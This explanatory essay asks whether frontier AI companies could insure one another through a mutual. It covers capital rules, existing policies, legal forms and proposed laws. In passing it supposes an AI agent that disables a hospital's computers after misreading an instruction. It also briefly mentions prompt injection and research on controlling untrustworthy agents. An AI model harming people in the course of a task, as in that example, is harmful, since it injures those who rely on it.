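# Mutual Insurance for Frontier AI Liability: Whether AI Companies Could Insure One Another Without Shareholders' Capital

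## How a mutual insurer works and why insurers hold capital

A mutual insurer is an insurance company whose policyholders own it. It has no outside shareholders. The people or companies that buy its policies elect its board, and whatever is left after claims and costs either stays in the company or goes back to them. The main alternative is the stock insurer, which raises money by selling shares and works for the profit of the investors who hold them. Mutuals are the smaller part of the industry but a substantial one. At the end of 2013 they held about $985 billion of American insurers' cash and investments, some 18 percent of the total, according to the NAIC's *Mutual Versus Stock Insurance Companies & Investment Portfolio Comparison*. (The NAIC is the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which US state regulators work together.)

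Several researchers want frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to form a mutual insurer that would pay the damages a member might owe if its systems did great harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a mutual, not yet created, in which the developers "would effectively insure each other against catastrophic risk". Whether it could pay a claim depends on where its money would come from and how much it must keep for losses that may never happen.

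### One year in a mutual's accounts

Car insurance is a simple example of how this works. State Farm (2026), a mutual and the largest US provider of car and home insurance combined, reported that drivers paid $71.3 billion in premiums in 2025. Claims and the cost of handling them took $52.6 billion, and agents, staff and all other expenses took $14.1 billion. That left $4.6 billion, which insurers call an underwriting gain.

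State Farm then declared a $5 billion policyholder dividend, a payment of surplus back to its members. It came to about $100 a vehicle, according to Bloomberg's *State Farm to Pay Record $5 Billion Dividend to Auto Clients* (2026). The company also cut its rates in 40 states, which will save drivers about $4.6 billion a year. A mutual can return money to its members as cash now or as lower prices later.

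The dividend was larger than the underwriting gain, but State Farm could afford it because its property and casualty companies earned a further $7.0 billion in 2025, mostly from investments. The group's net worth rose from $145.2 billion to $170.0 billion over the year, largely because the shares it owns went up. Insurers call this net worth "surplus". It is assets minus liabilities, the money available for losses beyond the expected ones.

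A year earlier, in 2024, car insurance lost $2.7 billion before investment income. Drivers paid $67.5 billion in premiums, while claims and expenses came to $70.2 billion. Home insurance did worse. Investment income covered almost all of these losses, leaving the property and casualty companies with an operating loss of $111 million for the year.

Progressive, State Farm's nearest rival in car insurance, is a stock insurer. Insurance Business' *State Farm outearns Progressive and Allstate in blockbuster 2025* reports that Progressive made $11.3 billion that year and State Farm made $12.9 billion. Progressive (2025) declared an annual dividend of $13.50 a share for 2025. Its *Form 10-K*, an annual filing with the US securities regulator, lists 585.9 million shares, so the dividend totals about $7.9 billion. Policyholders who own no shares have no claim to that money. State Farm's chief executive,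 Jon Farney, told reporters, "We don't have shareholders; we don't have a stock price to protect."

The two kinds of insurer also raise capital differently. A stock insurer gets its first capital from shareholders and can sell more shares when it needs more. A mutual has no shares to sell, so it builds capital mainly by keeping part of each year's earnings. State Farm has had 103 years to do this, whereas a new mutual would start with whatever its first members paid in. The NAIC notes that some mutuals convert into stock companies because they need cash to grow or to cover higher claims than they expected.

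After a very bad year, a stock insurer's loss comes out of its shareholders' capital, and they can lose no more than they invested. A mutual's loss comes out of surplus, the money that past and present members have left in it. Some mutuals can also make a member call, which requires members to pay extra after a loss, or borrow through surplus notes, loans that rank behind policyholders' claims. If an insurer's capital keeps falling, regulators intervene more and more and, as a last resort, take control (Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). Past that point, claims go unpaid. Members of a failed mutual lose both their ownership stake and their cover.

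### The capital rule

An insurer sets aside reserves for the claims it expects to pay, including those that have happened and that nobody has yet reported. Capital is a separate fund for the years in which the expectation turns out wrong. To decide how much it needs, an insurer chooses a small probability of failure that it can accept and holds enough to stay below it. Write L for the year's claims and costs, P for premiums and K for capital. At a level of 1 in 200, the rule is:

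Pr(L > P + K) ≤ 1/200

In words, the chance that losses use up both the premiums and the capital must be no more than half a percent in any year. European Union law sets the same limit in Article 101 of the Solvency II directive, *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, published by the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA. An insurer must be able to absorb a fall in its own funds so large that a bigger one would occur in only one year out of 200. The calculation covers falling investments, defaulting debtors and operating mishaps as well as claims, so L is a simplification.

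Two imaginary insurers show what the rule means for rare losses. One sells 10,000 small policies, and the other sells a single enormous one. Each expects to pay an average of $10 million a year in claims. For simplicity, both charge exactly that in premiums and have no other costs.

| | 10,000 small policies | One large policy |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a claim on each policy | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
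| Size of a claim | $100,000 | $1 billion |
| Expected claims | $10 million | $10 million |
| Claims in a 1-in-200 year | about $12.7 million | $1 billion |
| Capital needed | about $2.7 million | $990 million |
| Capital per dollar of expected claims | $0.27 | $99 |

The first insurer expects 100 claims a year. If the claims are independent, it would have only about 127 even in a 1-in-200 year. The second insurer faces at most one claim, and because the chance of that claim is greater than 1 in 200, the insurer must be able to pay it in full.

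If an insurer has n independent policies, each with the same chance p of a claim of the same size, the standard deviation of total claims divided by the expected total is √((1 − p)/(np)). For small p, that is close to 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of claims. With 100 expected claims, the standard deviation is about a tenth of the expected total. With one claim expected every hundred years, the standard deviation of a single year's claims is about ten times the expected total for that year.

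The first insurer needs less capital largely because its claims are independent. Suppose instead that a single cause, again with a 1 in 100 chance, led to claims on all 10,000 small policies in the same year. The total would be 10,000 times $100,000, or $1 billion, and the first insurer would need as much capital as the second. Selling more policies does not reduce the risk from correlated losses like these.

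Capital also costs money, because its suppliers could have used it elsewhere. If they want 8 percent a year for the risk, each insurer must charge its expected claims plus 0.08K. The small-policy insurer then needs a premium of about $10.2 million. The other needs about $83 million for the same $10 million of expected claims, and the remaining $73 million or so pays for the capital. A mutual pays nothing to outside investors, but its members bear a similar cost because they cannot spend the money they contribute on their own businesses.

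The rule can require no capital for a catastrophe with a yearly chance below 1 in 200. If the large policy instead covered a $3 billion loss with a yearly chance of 1 in 300, expected claims would still be $10 million. The insurer could satisfy the rule with no capital, because its chance of running out of money would be below 1 in 200, but it could pay almost none of the claim if the loss happened. An insurer for very rare losses would have to choose a stricter level than 1 in 200 or hold enough money to pay its policies in full.

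### Liability insurance, layers and reinsurance

Much insurance pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as a burnt building. Liability insurance pays people the policyholder has harmed, when the law makes the policyholder responsible, and usually covers the policyholder's legal costs. If a hospital gave patients the wrong doses because an AI system recommended them, and the injured patients sued the company that built the system, the company's liability insurer would defend the case and pay any damages, as far as the policy allowed.

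Every policy has a limit on what the insurer will pay, often for all claims in a year combined. Large companies therefore stack policies from different insurers in layers, each covering a band of loss. For example, a company might pay the first $10 million of any loss itself, while one insurer covers the band from $10 million to $50 million, a second from $50 million to $200 million, and a third from $200 million to $500 million. If a court awards $260 million, the company pays $10 million and the three insurers pay $40 million, $150 million and $60 million. If the award is $700 million, the company must also pay the $200 million above the top layer. Lawyers call a company that cannot pay that money judgment-proof, and its victims do not receive the unpaid amount.

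The insurer of the top layer is like the single-policy insurer in the table. It seldom pays anything, but when it does, it may owe the whole $300 million. Industry insiders told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get disproportionate attention from insurers. He finds this unsurprising, since such policies can add a lot to the variance of an insurer's losses.

An insurer can reduce the capital it needs by buying its own insurance, called reinsurance. It may reinsure a whole class of policies under one treaty or a single large risk on its own. If the single-policy insurer above passed on $800 million of its $1 billion exposure, it would need about $190 million of capital instead of $990 million, ignoring the price of the reinsurance. The reinsurer then has to hold capital against the exposure it takes on, but it can pool that exposure with risks such as hurricanes and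 shipwrecks, which are unlikely to cause losses in the same year. The buyer also takes on the risk that the reinsurer will fail to pay, and under EIOPA's text insurers must count that risk when they calculate their capital.

Liability claims can also arrive very late. A claims-made policy covers only claims that reach the insurer during the policy period or an agreed extension. An occurrence policy covers harm done while the policy was in force, whenever the victim sues, so it can leave an insurer exposed for decades. CNA Financial, an American insurer, had an underwriting loss of $815.2 million in 2025, and S&P Global (2026) gives higher-than-expected asbestos and environmental costs as one of the reasons. CNA has a reinsurance contract with Berkshire Hathaway for such injury claims from 1988 and earlier.

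Late claims make it risky for a mutual to pay dividends. If it returns surplus after several years with few claims, it may later need that money to pay claims on old policies, and some of the members who received it may have left by then.

### Legal forms in the United States and Bermuda

Policyholders can own their insurer through several legal forms, which differ in who may join and whether a state guaranty fund backs the insurer. Guaranty funds pay some of a failed insurer's unpaid claims with money from the state's other licensed insurers.

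| Form | Who may join | Does a state guaranty fund protect claimants? |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual company | Any customer the insurer accepts; membership comes with the policy | Yes, within limits, if the insurer holds a licence in that state |
| Reciprocal exchange | Subscribers who agree to insure one another | Yes, within limits, if the exchange holds a licence in that state |
| Group captive | The companies that own it, on terms they settle among themselves | As a rule, no |
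| Risk retention group | Only businesses with similar or related liability risks | No |
| Bermuda mutual or group captive | Depends on its constitution; for a captive, its owners | No, unless it also holds a licence in that state |

Membership in a mutual company is a set of legal rights. In Iowa, for example, the law defines it to include the right to vote and to share in any distribution of surplus. In a reciprocal exchange, each subscriber agrees by contract to take on a share of the others' risks, and a manager called the attorney-in-fact runs the exchange on their behalf. The NAIC's *Property and Casualty Insurance Guaranty Association Model Act* (2009), a template for state laws, includes licensed exchanges in the guaranty system on the same basis as other insurers.

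A group captive is an insurer that several companies own and that insures only them, so it is in substance a mutual, whatever its charter calls it. Trout and colleagues classify their proposed AI mutual as a group captive. A pure captive belongs to one company and insures only that company, so it does not pool risk with other companies.

Congress created the fourth form in 1981, when it let businesses join together to insure their product liability. In 1986 it extended the law to business liability in general. Under the *Liability Risk Retention Act of 1986*, a group needs a charter as a liability insurer in only one state. It can then operate in other states free of most of their insurance law, though those states keep some powers, such as those over fraud and groups in dangerous financial condition. Before it sells a policy, the group must file a plan that sets out its coverages, limits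 and rates.

In return for that freedom, every owner must be an insured member, and members must face similar or related liabilities. The group may sell only liability insurance to its members, plus reinsurance to groups in the same line. A risk retention group of AI developers could therefore pay people harmed by a member's model, but it could not insure the member's own data centres. It also could not exclude a rival developer solely to gain a competitive advantage over it. It would have a stronger case for refusing an applicant with poor safety practices, since the statute bans only exclusion for competitive advantage. Each policy must carry a notice that no state guaranty fund backs it.

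Companies that jointly own an insurer have long favoured Bermuda, which licenses such insurers under its own law. A Bermuda licence has no force in an American state. Under the NAIC model act, only insurers licensed in a state can belong to its guaranty fund, so if an unlicensed Bermuda insurer failed, the fund would pay nothing to its customers or the people they had harmed. The founders of a Bermuda company can reduce this problem by having a licensed American insurer issue the policy and pass the risk to Bermuda through reinsurance. They can no longer use the federal act, because it admits a Bermuda group only if it was licensed before 1985, and only for product liability and similar cover.

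A guaranty fund would make little difference to the largest AI losses. Most states cap payment at $300,000 or $500,000 a claim, though New York pays up to $1 million and Michigan $5 million, according to the *2025 Summary of Property and Casualty Insurance Guaranty Fund Statutes*, a survey of state laws by the National Conference of Insurance Guaranty Funds. Many states' funds also refuse claims from companies whose net worth exceeds a threshold between $10 million and $50 million, and a number of these, including those in Illinois and Missouri, can refuse claims from the companies' victims too. Elsewhere the fund pays the victim and then recovers the money from the company; one state law in the summary does this for companies worth more than $25 million. California has no net-worth rule. Frontier developers are worth far more than any of these thresholds, so a fund would at best pay people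 with modest injuries and then recover the money from the developer, if the developer was still solvent.

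## What AI companies can insure today

AI developers already carry insurance, as do deployers, the organisations that use AI systems in their own work or products. Almost all of this cover comes from policies that insurers designed for other risks. It would pay for many ordinary AI accidents but very little of the losses from a catastrophe.

### The policies that companies hold

Trout picks out three kinds of policy that matter most when somebody sues a developer.

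| Policy | What it mainly covers | An AI claim it might pay |
|---|---|---|
| Technology errors and omissions | Customers' financial losses from faulty technology or services | A coding agent puts a bug in a client's software |
| Commercial general liability | Bodily injury and damage to physical property | An AI system inside a factory machine injures a worker |
| Cyber | Data breaches and hacking | An agent opens a security hole, and thieves steal customer records |

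Some errors and omissions policies also cover copyright claims. Cyber policies are less dependable here, and Trout thinks only an unusual one would pay a claim against the company that built the agent. Large corporate customers rarely sign with a developer that lacks general liability and cyber cover.

Deployers buy the same kinds of liability policy, along with first-party insurance, which covers their own losses. A retailer might claim on this if its AI agent deleted its order records.

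Few of these policies mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover, because the policy neither explicitly covers nor excludes harm by an AI system. Trout and colleagues put most of insurers' exposure to AI agents in this category. Courts tend to side with the policyholder when a policy's wording is ambiguous. Brokers generally expect existing policies to pay for most or all of the kinds of AI loss that have happened so far, such as a chatbot inventing facts. A company with a small AI accident is therefore probably insured, though it may have to dispute the claim with its insurer. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a market that still has no clear standard, in which silent wording could lead to disputes over cyber, errors and omissions and other liability claims.

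Insurers have also collected little or no premium for this risk. Business spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300 percent in 2025, according to Trout and colleagues, while the policies that may have to pay for its failures stayed much the same. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but in a separate survey only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so they do not prove the underwriters wrong, but they give little reason for confidence.

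In the 2010s, insurers found that they owed money for cyberattacks under ordinary property and liability policies. They raised premiums, narrowed their cover and built better models of the risk. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) treats that episode as a rough guide to what they may do about AI.

### What the policies leave out

Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude losses from warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. These exclusions apply whether or not an AI system contributed to the loss. If criminals used a model to shut down a regional power grid, the developer's insurers could refuse the resulting claims because the grid is critical infrastructure. Insurers therefore need no new wording to exclude some of the disasters that most worry AI researchers.

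Even when no exclusion applies, the policy limits how much the insurer pays. Many policies cap the payment for a single error as well as the total for the year, and the cap for a single error can be far lower. Trout gives the example of a technology company with a limit of $5 million per claim. A data breach affects 100,000 of its customers, who file 50 lawsuits. Because all the lawsuits come from one breach, they count as one claim, and the insurer owes at most $5 million, or $50 per customer.

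Since 2025, insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, prepared new general liability exclusions for generative AI. Trout expected that cover for small accidents, which is fairly good now, could change rapidly if insurers adopted such wording in large numbers. Trout and colleagues, who also found in 2026 that insurers were beginning to write exclusions, accept that some may be necessary but point out that each one leaves businesses with less protection. Most business policies last a year, so a deployer can lose its AI cover at the next renewal even if it has had no accidents.

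Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude, for now, harm that starts with a failure at the company supplying the AI model. Three model suppliers account for over 80 percent of deployments, so a single defect could lead to claims from thousands of policyholders in the same year. This is the correlated loss that made 10,000 small policies as expensive to back as one enormous policy. The exclusion would push losses towards developers, because a deployer would have to recover its money from the developer through a lawsuit or a promise in their contract.

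Trout and colleagues doubt that insurers can start, as they usually do, by selling a little cover and expanding it as claims data accumulate. The length of task an AI agent can finish unaided doubles roughly every four months, so last year's claims are a poor guide to next year's. The worst incidents have also become more serious. A typical one in 2022 was a chatbot inventing a refund policy, while by 2025 and 2026 families were suing over deaths.

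Some insurers now sell policies that explicitly cover AI, known as affirmative cover, but the wording varies between insurers. Trout and colleagues think large companies could buy billions of dollars of this cover by 2030 if insurers share incident data, agree on safety standards and model how AI failures spread. Many contributors to their report know the market well but also stand to gain if it grows, because they work for insurers, brokers or the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer.

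### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

OpenAI has insurance for emerging AI risks, arranged through the broker Aon. The Financial Times heard conflicting figures for the size of the cover, the highest being $300 million, according to Semafor's October 2025 summary of its reporting. At the time, OpenAI faced copyright suits from authors and The New York Times that could cost it billions of dollars, and a suit by the family of a teenager who had died by suicide after using ChatGPT. OpenAI, which had raised $60 billion from investors, and Anthropic were both considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits, because insurers would not fully cover them.

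In 2025 a California judge gave preliminary approval to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement between Anthropic and a group of authors. That is five times the highest figure reported for OpenAI's cover, and Anthropic expected to pay part of it from its own funds. Copyright infringement is an old risk that some errors and omissions policies cover, and the dispute involved no physical damage or injuries. Developers can therefore run out of insurance in an ordinary commercial lawsuit, without any catastrophe.

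Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, gives a more recent account. Companies file an S-1 with the US securities regulator before they first sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the filing's warning that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than any single insurer, or even the whole industry, has the capacity to cover. Anthropic also warned that insurers might lack the expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, quotes Anthropic's statement in the filing that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

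Companies write the risk section of an S-1 partly to protect themselves, because shareholders who lose money will find it harder to sue over a danger the company had disclosed. Lawyers therefore have good reason to include even remote possibilities. Anthropic's warning comes from a well-informed buyer of insurance, but it includes no estimate of how much cover insurers would sell.

Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company also disclosed uncapped indemnities and rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance, and said that its insurance did not pay for all of the copyright settlement. An indemnity is a promise in a contract to pay the other party's losses from an agreed cause. A developer might promise, for example, to cover a customer whom a third party sues over the output of its model. An uncapped indemnity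 has no maximum, so if many customers made claims after the same failure, the developer would have to pay everything above its policy limits itself.

OpenAI may soon have to make similar disclosures. In September 2026 the law firms Cooley and Wachtell were working on its stock market listing, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*.

### Prices and the ceiling of private cover

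Insurers gave Trout quotes of 6 to 10 percent of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover. At those rates, a $300 million limit would cost a developer between $18 million and $30 million a year.

The hypothetical insurer with a single $1 billion policy needed a premium of about $83 million, or 8.3 percent of the limit, to cover a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a claim and the cost of its capital. Real quotes fall both above and below that rate. Real insurers need less capital for the policy because they can pool it with other risks, so quotes this high suggest that they either put the chance of a large claim above 1 in 100 or add a margin because they cannot estimate it. A company with billions in revenue could pay these high premiums. The harder constraint is the amount of coverage, which is not available much beyond $500 million.

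Other industries can buy far more coverage. The largest single policies that Trout found, for airlines and nuclear operators, have limits in the low billions of dollars. Some companies hold several policies of that size, and he estimates that no company has more than $20 billion in total. He treats this as the limit of commercial insurability.

American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, so $20 billion is less than 2 percent of it. They cannot commit much more to one company because the same surplus backs every other policy they have sold, including those that cover hurricanes, fires and car crashes. Trout estimates their yearly premiums at about $900 billion. If premiums average 2 to 3 percent of policy limits, the limits total $30 trillion to $45 trillion, or roughly 27 to 41 times the surplus. Insurers can promise that much only because they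 expect to pay a small part of it in any one year.

The $20 billion figure is a rough upper bound, drawn from industries with decades of accident records and established safety regulators. The highest reported figure for OpenAI's cover is 1.5 percent of that amount. Weak demand may explain part of the difference. Trout argues that founders of young companies tend to be overconfident about rare disasters, and that the race for market share discourages spending on protection against them. A developer that thinks a catastrophe very unlikely will not seek billions of dollars of cover at 6 to 10 percent a year.

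Whether a developer needs that much insurance depends partly on its wealth. In 2025, Trout thought a sudden $20 billion liability would not bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, but would probably ruin smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might have been able to raise the money from investors.

Anthropic's finances have since changed a great deal. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the company had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand, more than six times the $20 billion in Trout's test. It also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so much of the cash may be gone by the time a court awards damages. For developers of this size, a mutual would mainly ensure that the money is still there years later. Smaller developers could not pay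 a $20 billion claim at all.

### Who would be liable

Insurers also have to guess how courts would divide the blame for a large AI disaster. Suppose an extortionist uses an AI model to find a flaw in a water company's control software and poisons a town's supply. The victims could sue the extortionist, who probably has little money. They could also sue the water company, the software company or the model's developer. To win a negligence claim against the developer, they would have to show that it failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their injuries. Under product liability law, they would have to argue that the model is a product and that it was defective.

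Courts have little experience with claims of this kind. The AI lawsuits of the past few years have mostly concerned copyright, individual deaths and bad advice, and each has centred on one company's system. Legislators in New York and California have defined catastrophic AI harm in safety bills, but the bills deal with companies' safety practices and leave most questions about damages to the courts.

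Trout sees growing agreement among scholars that developers, rather than the users of their systems, can prevent such losses most cheaply. In the economic theory of law, that is a reason to make developers pay. For a narrow set of catastrophes, he has proposed making developers strictly liable, so victims would not need to prove carelessness, and exclusively liable, so nobody else would owe damages. Liability would be capped, and the developer's insurer would be responsible for the whole claim up to the cap. Under present law, the developer might owe all of the damages from the same disaster, a share of them or nothing.

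This uncertainty greatly affects how much capital the rule requires. Take a $1 billion disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 100, and suppose for simplicity that courts would make the developer pay either all of the damages or none. If the developer has a 10 percent chance of losing in court, its insurer faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying in any year. That is below the 1 in 200 threshold, so the rule requires no capital. If the developer has a 90 percent chance of losing, the technology is no more dangerous, but the insurer faces a 9 in 1,000 chance of paying. That is above the threshold, so the insurer must be able to pay the full $1 billion.

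An insurer that covers many industries could absorb one surprising judgment against an AI company. A mutual whose members were all frontier developers would be much more exposed, because a ruling that made one member liable for its users' crimes would probably apply to the others too.

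## The case for an insurer owned by AI companies

Supporters of a mutual expect it to pay for disasters that commercial insurers exclude or will cover only up to a few hundred million dollars. They also expect it to give each AI company a financial reason to care how safely its rivals work. Their favourite precedent is the Philadelphia Contributionship, America's first fire insurance mutual, which Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752. Wooden houses in the city stood close together, and owners who were careless with fire did not bear the full cost when it spread. Trout, Dattani and Kvist point out in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that the Contributionship also encouraged brick construction and improved firefighters' equipment, and they expect insurers to make AI safer in similar ways.

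Five recent proposals would have AI companies share one another's losses. Trout, a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), wrote or co-wrote three of them. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, and a co-founder, Rajiv Dattani, co-wrote two. AIUC develops safety standards, audits and risk models for AI and sells insurance for AI agents. Fortune (2025) reported that it launched with $15 million in seed funding. A law that forced developers to insure against catastrophe would create demand for AIUC's products and services. According to a note on Trout's *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), he finished the research behind his 2025 article before he joined AIUC, and AIUC did not pay for it.

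### Why developers might take too little care

Insurance can make accidents more likely. A driver whose insurer pays for every dent has less reason to park carefully, which economists call moral hazard. Insurers try to limit moral hazard by leaving part of each loss with the customer, inspecting customers, charging careless ones more, and refusing to cover those who ignore safety rules. In Trout's terms, insurance has a "net regulatory effect" when these efforts prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. He expects this net effect to be largest where companies would otherwise take far too little care, so he looks for reasons why frontier developers might take too little.

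The textbook reason is that a company has little incentive to prevent harm it could not pay for. Trout was surprised to conclude that other pressures matter more in AI. The richest developers could pay a $20 billion judgment. He also doubts that OpenAI's Sam Altman or xAI's Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash at all times.

Trout puts more weight on competition for customers. It gives developers good reason to fix common faults, because a company whose chatbot stops inventing facts will win business from the others, but a safeguard against a disaster that may never happen wins few sales. Trout cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. When the question listed biased decisions among the examples of such research, the same percentage wanted higher priority,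 but fewer chose "much more". He infers that developers neglect catastrophic risks in particular. The survey measured opinions about priorities, though, not what companies spend.

Each AI developer also has a reason to wait for others to do safety research, because the developer that makes a discovery pays for all of the work and its rivals can then copy the result. The industry's reputation creates a similar problem. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry. Trout thinks a comparable AI accident would hurt every developer, including the careful ones, yet a developer that skimps on safety keeps all of the savings.

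Well-intentioned companies can also release dangerous models if each decides alone. Suppose a new kind of model is dangerous, and each developer able to build it has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases it is about 23 percent with five developers (1 − 0.95⁵) and about 40 percent with ten. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Trout sees a mutual as the nearest practical way to let rivals vote on one another's behaviour, because all members would help elect its board.

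### A law to bring the mutual into being

Trout does not expect developers to form a mutual on their own, because they compete too fiercely and each may think a disaster too unlikely to justify the premium. He therefore wants the law to require insurance, and he contrasts the version he recommends with one he thinks would achieve little.

| | The version he expects to achieve little | The version he recommends |
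|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harm covered | A wide variety, including small and frequent accidents | Specific catastrophes |
| Minimum limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may write many | Insurers may not exclude infrastructure failure or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm |
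| Pure captives | Allowed | Barred |
| Insurer's financial rating | No minimum | "A" or higher from AM Best, an agency that grades insurers |

Trout predicts that under the weaker law, several specialist insurers would compete for the new customers. Some would underprice their policies to win market share and collect claims data, and would put little effort into studying the risk beforehand. The largest developers would meet the requirement through their own pure captives instead of buying from these insurers.

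A pure captive would satisfy such a law without changing the developer's behaviour. Its owner would still face pressure to release models quickly and would still be optimistic about the risk of disaster. The captive also has no outside customers who might leave if its rating fell, so it could take on more risk whenever its parent wished. Captives would hurt smaller developers too. If Google and Microsoft insured themselves, few companies would be left to share the risk, and a small developer that could not find a $2 billion policy could not legally operate.

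The rating requirement addresses a different weakness of mutuals. Their customers own them, so they might press for premiums that are too low. Trout expects an insurer that must keep an "A" rating to resist that pressure, since it would lose the rating if it had too little money to meet its obligations.

But banning captives does not create insurance. Commercial cover runs out slightly above $500 million, a quarter of Trout's suggested minimum. Trout thinks a law that stopped AI development because nobody would sell the required policy would be a pyrrhic victory. He recommends that policymakers use both a carrot and a stick.

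Trout would combine help in forming a mutual with a threat to create a joint underwriting association, a pool in which commercial insurers must together cover a risk they would rather avoid. Regulators have to approve such pools and usually do so only when the ordinary market has failed. Trout expects an association to charge developers much more than a mutual would, so the threat should encourage them to organise their own insurer first. If they cannot agree, the association would be the fallback, which he regards as an "excellent second best".

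The threat would be credible only if the association could raise the money. Lawmakers could compel commercial insurers to join, but those insurers already refuse to write policies of this size. The few companies involved would have to put up billions of dollars to cover a small number of customers, and they would probably lobby hard against the idea. Trout's argument for using both tools is strongest if lawmakers would accept a pool with a limit below $2 billion.

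### Cheaper cover and more safety research

Trout expects a mutual to have lower premiums because it returns its surplus to its members. If five developers each bought $2 billion of cover at 8 percent, the middle of the range that insurers quoted him for smaller policies, they would together pay $800 million a year. After ten years without a claim, the mutual would have collected $8 billion and could return whatever it did not need to hold for later losses.

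The members bear the cost of the capital, so the saving is smaller than it looks. A developer that could spend the money on computing power may want a higher return than an insurance investor would. The more important part of Trout's case is that the mutual could make disasters less likely, which would clearly leave members better off.

Trout gives several reasons to expect a mutual to improve safety. Members own the insurer, so they keep the benefit when they reduce their losses. They also know more about one another's technology than an outside insurer could learn, which should help the mutual set accurate premiums. Developers could lend it engineers for a time, as companies in the nuclear industry have done. Trout adds that most of the best-known cases of insurers improving safety involve mutuals. Successes attract more study than failures, so those cases are not evidence of how often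 mutuals fail to make their industries safer.

Trout's recommended law would probably leave one insurer with the whole market, which he counts as an advantage. When insurers compete, one may pay for research that makes a customer safer, only for a rival to offer that customer a lower premium. The customer might also decide that it no longer needs insurance. A single insurer whose customers had to buy its coverage would not lose its investment in either way. Trout cites Gebhard Kirchgässner's work on Swiss housing insurance among the evidence that monopoly insurers spend more on preventing losses.

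A mutual whose first claim might be $2 billion could not start small and learn from its claims, so it would have to work out in advance how a disaster might happen. Trout thinks it would fund research on controlling AI agents that may not be trustworthy and on testing models for dangerous abilities. He does not expect it to pay for entirely new ways of building AI, because those would not help with the products its members already sell.

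Trout's argument depends on negligence law, under which courts often compare a company's conduct with normal practice in its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry can therefore keep damages down by keeping industry standards low. If its researchers found a better safeguard, any insured company that failed to adopt it would be easier to sue. The insurer would still want companies to meet the existing standard, but it might not want to raise it. A mutual would have this incentive too, since all its owners would be potential defendants. Trout's remedy is the strict liability he has proposed for catastrophes, under which preventing harm would be the only way to avoid paying.

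Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff object, based on the history of cyber insurance, that insurers will find it very hard to compare the risks of different AI companies. Trout accepts that the problem is serious, but replies that a government agency would face it too, and that most of the expertise is inside the AI companies, where a mutual could draw on it. An insurer can also refuse cover to companies that lack basic protections. Some cyber insurers already require customers to use a second login step, and an AI insurer could require defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material an AI system reads.

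Even crude premiums could help. If the mutual could not tell a careful developer from a careless one, it could still charge each according to how widely customers used its models. This would make rapid deployment more expensive, though it would not reward better safeguards. Trout thinks competition is probably causing companies to deploy too quickly.

Rough pricing does not protect an insurer from a danger that nobody has thought of. Trout compared how insurers handled cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism, and found that they priced known risks fairly well, even when the figures were uncertain. They suffered ruinous losses from terrorism in 2001 and from business closures during the COVID-19 pandemic because they had not taken such events into account. He suggests that the law should require the AI insurer to search systematically for new threats, perhaps together with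 the government.

### Investigating accidents

Lawsuits are a poor way to uncover the causes of technical failures. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) argues that courts are slow and lack the expertise for frontier AI. Most cases also end in a settlement that lawyers draft, without any expert inquiry into what went wrong. The article proposes that a mutual, with its members' money at stake, should enforce standards, have peers review incidents and pool safety research.

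An AI agent might disable a hospital's computers after misreading a routine instruction. If the hospital sued the developer and settled, rival developers might never learn which safeguard had failed. In a mutual, engineers from the other members could study the agent's records, and the insurer could then require every member to fix the same weakness before renewing their cover. The reviewers would work for competitors, so the developer would have to trust them with details of its technology when it had the most to hide. Whether members would do this is one of the main uncertainties about the idea.

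### The mutual as one layer of a tower

A $2 billion policy would cover 2 percent of the damages from a $100 billion disaster. For losses of that size, the July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues proposes a smaller role for the mutual, as one layer in a tower, the stack of insurance layers that large companies already use. Other payers, including commercial insurers, investors in catastrophe bonds, rival developers and the state, would cover the layers above and below it.

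They expect private markets to cover catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars, though with difficulty. They think governments would have to supply most of the money for losses above about $50 billion, which they call "societal-scale". In their plan, private payers cover the first losses and the state covers the rest. The state could demand security measures, openness or premiums in return for its promise to pay.

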